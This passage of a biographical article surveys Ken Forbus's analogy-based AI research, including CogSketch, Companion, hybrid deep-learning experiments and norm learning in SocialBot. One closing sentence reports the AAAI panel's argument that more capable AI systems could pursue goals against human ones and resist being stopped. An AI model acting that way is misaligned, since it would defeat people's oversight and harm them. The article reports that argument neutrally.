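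CyclePad took a related idea into classrooms. *Intelligent Computer Assisted Instruction in Thermodynamics* traces it to work in the mid-1990s by Forbus and his students at Northwestern and Peter Whalley at Oxford. Students build a thermodynamic cycle, such as a power plant or refrigerator, from components, and CyclePad calculates how it performs. They can also see the reasoning behind each value, according to *CyclePad*, a page about the program from the software company Franz.

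Baher (1998), in *How articulate virtual labs can help in thermodynamics education*, surveyed students who had used CyclePad at three schools. The students reported understanding thermodynamics better and learning some problem-solving strategies. These reports are encouraging, but students often misjudge how much they have learned, and a survey can't separate the effect of the software from that of the course.

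### CogSketch

Most AI research on sketches tries to recognize what somebody has drawn. Forbus's group designed CogSketch to work without relying on recognition, because the same drawing can stand for many things. A circle might be a wheel, a planet or an orbit. People sketching together don't have to rely on recognition either, since they usually say what they mean.

The user draws on the screen, marks which lines belong to which object, and labels each object with a concept from a large knowledge base. The group calls each labeled piece of drawing a glyph. An entity glyph stands for a thing, such as a fish. A relation glyph, usually an arrow, connects two other glyphs, for example to show that one animal eats another. An annotation glyph adds information such as a direction of motion.

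CogSketch then breaks each shape into edges and describes them qualitatively by whether they are straight or curved, their rough orientation, and their size relative to the rest of the drawing. It joins edges into closed loops, which suggest surfaces. It also calculates relations between glyphs, such as "above", "left of", "touching" and "inside". The output is a set of statements that SME can compare.

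*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), an outside assessment, objects that CogSketch and SME cannot represent numbers, continuous quantities or arithmetic. This is overstated for CogSketch, which stores coordinates and calculates its spatial relations from them. But the objection does apply when drawings are compared through categories, because such a comparison can't distinguish two slightly different angles that CogSketch has put in the same category.

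The group's best-known test of CogSketch used Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which each puzzle shows a pattern of drawings with one missing, and the test-taker chooses the drawing that completes it. In Lovett and Forbus's 2017 model, CogSketch describes the drawings and SME compares them to find the pattern. Gentner and Forbus report that the model scored at the 61st percentile, somewhat better than a typical person.

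Gentner and Forbus point out that psychologists regard Raven's matrices as the best predictor of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The test predicts this in humans because people who do well on it tend to do well on other reasoning tasks. The same may not be true of a program built to solve visual puzzles, so the score can't measure the program's general intelligence. The group has used the same visual representations for geometric analogies and for tasks that involve picking the odd image out. That makes it less likely that the researchers tailored the representations to a single test, although all of these tasks involve comparing simple figures.

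### Sketch worksheets

The most widely used application of SME is the sketch worksheet, a drawing exercise that students do in CogSketch. The instructor draws a solution, looks through the facts that CogSketch computes about it, and attaches advice to the important ones. When a student asks for feedback, SME aligns the student's sketch with the instructor's and finds the differences. If a difference involves a fact with advice attached, the student sees that advice.

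In a geoscience exercise, for example, an instructor might mark the fact that a fault cuts through a layer of rock. A student could draw the layer in a different style or a little higher on the page without penalty, but would get the instructor's advice if the fault stopped short of the layer. A program that compared the two images pixel by pixel would flag all three differences.

Each worksheet also keeps the full history of what the student did, according to the Spatial Intelligence and Learning Center's *Projects*. The center, funded by the National Science Foundation, supported the development of CogSketch and has used the worksheets to teach students how to map one side of an analogy to the other.

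Instructors have used sketch worksheets with students of several ages, in geoscience and other subjects. Forbus and his coauthors described two of these deployments in a 2018 paper that won a prize for deployed applications. Gentner and Forbus treat this use as evidence that SME is robust, and it is good evidence, because students draw in ways no researcher planned for. A successful deployment doesn't establish whether a class learns more with the worksheets than with paper and a teacher's comments.

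### Companion

Around the time of the move, Forbus and Gentner drafted a plan for a much larger program. *Similarity-based Cognitive Architecture* (1990) proposed a cognitive architecture that would use analogy for as much of its reasoning as possible. Most existing architectures either left analogy out or turned to it when their other methods got stuck. Forbus and Gentner wanted their program to work through a thermodynamics textbook and then solve problems as well as a college student who had taken an introductory course.

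They also had a methodological reason. Many architectures stored knowledge as rules of the form "if this is true, do that". A programmer can write the same knowledge as rules in many different ways, so a model built from them makes few firm predictions about people. SME is sensitive to the form of a description, so a modeler has to find one that supports both the right inferences and sensible comparisons. Forbus and Gentner wrote in the plan that they had done very little thinking about control, meaning how the program would decide what to do next, and would welcome suggestions.

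The group eventually built an architecture called Companion. Forbus writes on his web page that its purpose is to explore the hypothesis that analogy and qualitative representations are at the core of human cognition. In Companion, SME compares situations, MAC/FAC retrieves past ones, and SAGE forms general concepts.

Companion can learn by reading text and turning it into statements that it can reason with later. With CogSketch, it can learn from text and drawings together. In 2023 Constantine Nakos and Forbus combined large language models with the group's symbolic language system to improve this learning. Companion has also learned to play games and solve textbook problems by analogy with earlier examples. Other experiments used it to model conceptual change, in which a person replaces one explanation of something with another. These results show that the same few components can serve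 many purposes. But they come from separate projects, so they don't show that a single Companion has acquired all these abilities over a long period of use.

The public has used one Companion system, an information kiosk that the group developed with Microsoft Research. It grew out of a course on conversational AI that Forbus taught in spring 2018, and the computer science department installed it in its building that September. Visitors speak to the kiosk, which uses analogy to help interpret each question, then gives information about the department or directions to an office or classroom. Northwestern Engineering's *Approaching AI with Common Sense in Mind* quotes Forbus saying that AI systems should learn for years "without needing teams of engineers". The kiosk was a modest step in that direction, since it covers only one department.

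### *Qualitative Representations*

Forbus set out the other half of the Companion hypothesis in a 2018 book, *Qualitative Representations: How People Reason and Learn about the Continuous World*. He mainly claims that people understand and use numbers but also have a qualitative layer of representation, which divides the continuous world into meaningful units. Northwestern Engineering gives the example of a water pipe, which anyone can see might freeze and burst on a cold day. Forbus argues that this layer is the foundation of practical reasoning and that AI systems need one too.

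*Hybrid primal sketch* (Forbus, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2012 neuroscience study by Prin Amorapanth and others as part of converging evidence that the brain uses schematic representations, computed from images, when it processes relations between things. This supports the idea of a layer between the image and the concept, but it doesn't establish that the layer uses CogSketch's particular relations. Findings about spatial relations also may not hold for heat or pressure.

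### Adding deep learning to CogSketch

The 2025 paper takes its name from the primal sketch, an idea of David Marr, with whom Forbus had worked at MIT. Marr proposed that early vision turns an image into edges, symbols tied to particular places in the image, and that later stages of vision work from these symbols. Forbus and colleagues replace the early stages with existing deep-learning programs and give the results to CogSketch. When a recognizer outlines a region of a photograph and labels it "shoe", CogSketch treats the outline and label as if a person had drawn and typed them. It then computes the usual relations, and SAGE learns from them.

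The paper mostly gathers experiments from 2018 to 2023. The simplest used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. After seeing 10 examples of each digit once, the analogical learner classified 54.9 percent of new digits correctly. It reached 76.2 percent with 100 examples and 85 percent with 500, after which more examples hardly helped. LeNet-5, a neural network from 1998, did no better than chance with fewer than 1,000 training examples, but it reached 99.2 percent after going through 6,000 examples of each digit 20 times. The result supports the group's claim that analogical learning works with little data, but the comparison was only with a very old network, and even that network is far better with plenty of data.

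A harder test used pictures from children's coloring books, including some of animals wearing hats, with 10 examples in each of 19 categories. The group also tried a version of its learner that describes each drawing at three levels, from the outline inward.

| Method | Accuracy on coloring-book pictures |
|---|---|
| LeNet-style network | 5.3% (chance) |
| ResNet50, a larger network | 10.5% |
| ResNet50, already trained on other images | 21.1% |
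| Analogical learning | 29.5% |
| Analogical learning at three levels | 37.4% |

Analogy clearly does better here, though even the best version was wrong more than 60 percent of the time. On a much larger set of 20,000 sketches in 250 categories, the three-level learner got 69.9 percent right after a single pass through the training data. The only systems that scored higher had generated extra training examples or had already trained on huge collections of other images. This exception is important because such training is now routine.

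Photographs were more difficult. In one experiment the learner had to name the relation between two objects, such as a person who "wears" shoes. When it was given the correct outlines and labels for the objects, its top 50 guesses for an image included 52.4 percent of the relations people had marked, about average compared with earlier systems. When it had to use a recognizer to find the objects, the figure fell to 16.1 percent, which the group still considered competitive. The learner's advantage is that people can read what it has learned. One of its generalizations about "wears" is that the thing worn overlaps the person, is small by comparison, and is probably pants, shoes, jeans or shorts.

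The paper's new experiment is a pilot study of 490 food-web diagrams, in which arrows connect animals and plants to whatever eats them. Deep-learning programs find the text, arrows and pictures and turn them into the three kinds of glyph. The system then links each arrow to the nearest pictures and works out what eats what. Without training on the task, it scored 56.0 percent on F1, a measure that penalizes both wrong and missed answers. Forbus and his colleagues also gave the system's answers to large models that accept images, to see whether this would improve the results. As a control, they gave the same models only the text from the diagram.

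| Model | Alone | With the text | With the system's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.4% | 52.0% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 61.4% | 62.4% | 71.9% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 69.2% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.7% | 76.5% | 77.3% |

For the first three models, the system's answers helped much more than the text did, so the gain did not come only from reading the labels. GPT-4o with this help did better than either GPT-4o or the group's system alone, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model in the test, gained only 0.6 points. Much stronger models have appeared since, and they may gain nothing from this kind of help.

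The system also depended on a lot of human preparation. The researchers added a separate method for thin arrows, which the other programs often missed. In all of these experiments, a person chose the vision programs and arranged them for the task. Forbus and colleagues plan to have Companion do this itself.

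## Honors, present role and public views on humanlike AI

Forbus is a fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the Association for Computing Machinery, the Cognitive Science Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

The Cognitive Science Society's *Society Fellows* explains that its governing board elects researchers for sustained excellence and a lasting influence on the field, and that long service to the society is not enough. The list includes Gentner and Pat Hayes, as well as two of Forbus's rivals in the debates over analogy, Keith Holyoak and Douglas Hofstadter. Forbus chaired the society in 2011. (Some copies of his Wikipedia article name AAAI instead, which is a mistake.)

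That same year he won a Humboldt Research Award. According to the McCormick School of Engineering, the German foundation that gives the award chooses academics whose discoveries, theories or insights have significantly influenced their disciplines, and it cited Forbus's research and teaching. The award came with €60,000 and an invitation to work in Germany. The University of Bremen announced that Forbus and Gentner would spend six months at a spatial cognition center it ran with the University of Freiburg. More than 70 computer scientists, psychologists and linguists there studied how people and robots learn their way around. Forbus and Gentner stayed in 2012 and 2013 as fellows of the Hanse-Wissenschaftskolleg, a nearby institute for advanced study.

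In January 2018 Forbus won the first Herbert A. Simon Prize for Advances in Cognitive Systems, which came with $10,000. The prize, named after one of the founders of AI, is for people who advance the understanding of intelligence by building and studying programs capable of high-level thought. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Ken Forbus Receives Inaugural Herbert A. Simon Prize*, he won for his work on qualitative reasoning, analogy, sketch understanding and cognitive architectures, and on how these relate to human thought. The announcement mentions three of his fellowships but not the one from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which he probably received later.

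### Posts and teaching

Forbus was still at Northwestern in May 2026, when he gave it as his affiliation in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026). He is a professor of education in the learning sciences group of the university's education school.

His home page, last edited in June 2025, describes his usual teaching year. In the fall he teaches an introduction to cognitive modeling, in which students experiment with existing AI systems and don't need to program. In the winter he alternates between a course on designing problem solvers, which involves a lot of Lisp programming, and one on knowledge representation, in which students use Companion. In the spring he teaches either conversational AI or a seminar on changing topics. In 1998 he started a course on computer game design, which he believes was the first in the United States.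 Instead of a final exam, it ended with a party where guests from the department played the students' games, and the guests' reactions counted toward the grades.

Outside the university, Forbus has helped set research priorities. An AAAI conference program lists him as a co-chair for "integrated intelligence" on a 20-year roadmap for American AI research, intended to guide funding agencies and Congress. AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, also chose him as one of 24 researchers to assess the state of the field in a published report (AAAI, 2025). He has spoken to wider audiences at a 2022 conference of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, and in a May 2025 interview on the podcast STEM-Talk.

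### Understanding minds by building them

When he received the Simon Prize, Forbus said that Simon's work had always inspired him. Simon believed that scientists could learn about intelligence by trying to build things that capture aspects of the mind. On his home page, Forbus similarly argues to students that if minds are a kind of computation, then a program is a way to state a theory of the mind as well as to simulate one.

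Because of this goal, Forbus considers a program a poor theory of human thought if it reaches the right answer in a way no person would, even if the program is useful. His group therefore compares its programs with people on errors and reaction times as well as scores.

Northwestern Engineering's *Making Computers Reason and Learn by Analogy* (2016) quotes Forbus as saying, "In terms of thinking like humans, analogies are where it's at." Research that used SME to model how people resolve a moral dilemma by comparing it with another situation prompted the comment.

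### Apprentices instead of the Turing test

Forbus (2016), in *Software Social Organisms*, argued that no single test could measure progress toward human-level AI, including the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He proposed building "software social organisms", programs that would learn to take part in human culture as apprentices do. Researchers could then take separate measurements, such as how well a program communicates through different channels, how many subjects it can handle, and how much it knows by human standards.

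He developed the idea in *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*, a chapter for the OECD written when the language model GPT-3 was still recent. He described the AI systems then in use as "pipelines". People design a pipeline for a particular range of tasks, collect its data, inspect its results and repair it when conditions change. He estimated that each of the big voice assistants needed hundreds or thousands of engineers. An organism, by contrast, would have to choose its own learning goals and keep itself working.

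Forbus called this "integrated intelligence" and expected it to be the fourth revolution in AI, after deep learning, automated reasoning and knowledge graphs, which are large collections of explicit facts. He defined a revolution as a great improvement that people already use widely and benefit from, and he accepted that Companion and other cognitive architectures had not yet met that definition.

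Forbus also gave a more detailed plan for testing in the chapter. Psychologists gave up long ago on measuring human intelligence with a single test, and he wanted specialists in mental testing to work with AI researchers on a set of tests for learning, knowledge, reasoning and agency. He expected agency to be the hardest to test, because it involves managing one's own learning for years and eventually decades. A series of increasingly difficult problems might serve as an approximation.

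He also thought that people would come to trust such systems more through experience, as they do with working dogs and draft horses, than through engineers' formal checks. The comparison is imperfect because a company can replace a program overnight with a version that behaves differently, and years of experience with the old version may then be a poor guide.

### Doubts about deep learning

Forbus called deep learning a valuable technology, but his OECD chapter describes three limitations. The first is brittleness, meaning that a small change in the input can greatly change the output. For example, a few patches on a stop sign can make a vision system read it as a speed limit sign. Language systems had similar problems. Some did almost as well on multiple-choice reading tests without seeing the questions. They had learned which answers tended to go with which texts, so the tests were not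 measuring comprehension.

The second limitation is the amount of data these systems need. Forbus and two colleagues estimated that a person would need to live about 6,800 years to see as much Go as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players. Its successor AlphaZero was more efficient, but its 21 million training games would still take a person nearly 4,800 years at about 12 games a day. By contrast, a human office assistant can learn a routine task without hundreds of examples.

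The third is opacity. A deep-learning system stores what it has learned in huge sets of numbers that usually have no clear meaning, so it is hard to find out why it made a mistake or how to fix it. Forbus acknowledged that people can't explain much of their own perception or skill either, and that for skills, measuring performance is often enough. But scientists, engineers, lawyers and doctors have to give reasons for their conclusions.

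He sees analogical learning as an answer to the last two problems, because it needs less data and people can read what it learns. Gentner and Forbus add that it can learn from one example at a time. But the group's experiments with drawings don't show that analogy could replace deep learning across the tasks deep learning now performs.

Parts of Forbus's OECD chapter are out of date. He described GPT-3's writing as often incoherent over longer stretches and its statements as often simply wrong. This no longer fairly describes the best language models, which have since helped to solve major open problems in mathematics. His comparison of human and machine reasoning is also dated. He considered AI systems far better than people at long chains of reasoning, but narrow and inflexible. He had in mind systems such as the model checkers that Amazon's engineers use to find bugs that may appear only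 after more than 30 events in a row. Language models now cover most subjects and can often turn a problem described in everyday words into a technical one, a step that Forbus calls model formulation and had counted among the remaining human strengths.

The objection about data has held up better, since language models still learn from far more text than anyone could read. But it matters less in practice than for a theory of the mind, because a company can train a model once and serve millions of people with it. Forbus himself expected AI assistants to pool their experience into a library larger than any person could acquire. Opacity remains a serious problem, and a model's fluent account of its reasoning may be inaccurate.

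Forbus was not unusual in thinking that symbolic AI would still be needed. AAAI surveyed 475 people for the 2025 report, and slightly more than half of them answered the questions on reasoning. Of those, 61.8 percent thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. People who work on symbolic methods may have been especially likely to answer, and the survey came before the mathematical results of 2026.

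In December 2025 Gentner and Forbus called it an open question whether generative AI can process analogies without the help of a symbolic system. Correct answers alone can't settle this, because a language model may have seen a similar analogy in its training text or may reach the answer in some other way. In August 2026 Melanie Mitchell, who built Copycat with Hofstadter, argued on Quanta Magazine's podcast *The Joy of Why* that researchers lack good methods for measuring machine cognition and could adapt the ones psychologists use with babies and animals. One of Mitchell's cautionary examples is a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. The horse was reacting to unintended cues from the people around it, much as the reading programs in Forbus's chapter relied on clues in the answers.

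Mitchell's program and SME represented opposite sides of the dispute over hand-coded inputs, but Mitchell and Forbus agree that AI researchers need to learn about testing from psychologists. A language model that reliably produces useful analogies may be enough for someone who only wants to use them. Forbus's scientific question is whether the model produces them as people do, and passing every practical test might not settle that.

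### Teaching a program what people allow

An apprentice also has to learn what other people will and won't allow. Forbus has worked on this with Taylor Olson, who is now at the University of Iowa. In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022), they studied how a program can learn norms from ordinary statements, such as "do not share my medical records". The program turns each statement into a record with three main parts: the situation where the norm applies, the behavior it covers, and whether that behavior is obligatory, optional or impermissible.

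A program that accepts whatever people tell it can easily be taught harmful norms, such as that hurting someone is fine. Two later papers on Northwestern University's list of Forbus's selected publications deal with the reliability of what people say. In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (2023), Olson and Forbus tried to counter deliberate bad teaching by giving the program basic moral principles that don't depend on its teachers. *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions* (2024) is about inferring what people believe from what they say. Belief functions, an alternative to ordinary probabilities, let a program distinguish between having no evidence about a norm and having evidence on both sides.

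The 2026 paper deals with people who change their minds. Olson and colleagues imagine a woman called Karli who keeps adding to her instructions about her medical records. The program has to work out what she now wants, although some of her statements conflict. It begins by assuming that she doesn't want anything shared, and then applies rules that give these results:

| Karli's instructions | What the program concludes |
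|---|---|
| First, don't share my records; later, you may tell my husband about my prescriptions | It may tell her husband about the prescriptions, but nothing else |
| First, you must tell my children about my health conditions; later, don't share my records | It may not tell anyone, including the children |
| You may share my records; don't tell my husband about my prescriptions (in either order) | It may share the records, but may not tell her husband about the prescriptions |
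| You may share my records; don't upset my husband (in either order) | It may share the records unless doing so would upset him |

If the prohibition covers everything the permission covers, the later statement overrides the earlier one. Otherwise, the prohibition applies wherever the two overlap, regardless of which Karli stated first. Olson and colleagues proved that under these rules the program can never infer that she both permits and forbids the same act.

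The norms only limit what the program does. When Karli says that it *must* tell her children something, the program concludes only that it is allowed to tell them if the subject comes up. It doesn't go and find them.

The researchers tested the rules in SocialBot, an assistant built on Companion that people can talk to through Microsoft Teams. Users tell SocialBot what food, drinks and academic subjects they like, and whom it may tell. When somebody asks about another user's tastes, SocialBot looks up the answer, then checks whether that user would permit it to reply. If it has no answer, it says it doesn't know. If it has one but may not share it, it says, "Sorry I can't say." That refusal protects the details but reveals that the user has told SocialBot something relevant.

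For the experiment, Olson and colleagues wrote 1,536 short dialogues covering the possible kinds of conflict. Each contained two preferences, two norms and a question, and SocialBot answered every question correctly. They compared this result with random guessing among five possible replies, a very weak baseline for a program that follows explicit rules.

The researchers also decided which answers were correct. In one dialogue, a user called Plato, who likes juice and soda, tells SocialBot not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then says it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the researchers count "I can't say" as the correct reply. The prohibition covers all drinks but only one listener, while the permission covers one drink and all listeners. Neither falls entirely within the other, so the prohibition wins. But Plato may well have meant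 that Socrates could now hear about the juice. The perfect score is good evidence that SocialBot can apply the rules in a conversation, but not that the rules match what people mean.

Olson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of action, on artificial dialogues, and that the program can't weigh several people's wishes against each other. It also needs enough background knowledge to recognize, for example, that a prescription is part of a medical record. They criticize language models as easy to manipulate and lacking a theoretical basis for reasoning about norms. SocialBot's rules are easier to inspect, and the proof about contradictions is an advantage. But the researchers didn't give the same dialogues to a language model, so the experiment can't show which would respect people's wishes better.

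This work concerns everyday permissions, but the AAAI panel's report also covers much larger dangers. Its chapter on ethics and safety, chaired by Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, includes the argument that AI systems more capable than people could pursue goals that conflict with human ones, and that people might be unable to stop them. Forbus served on the panel, but neither his OECD chapter nor the 2026 paper gives his views on catastrophic risk or on how governments should regulate AI.
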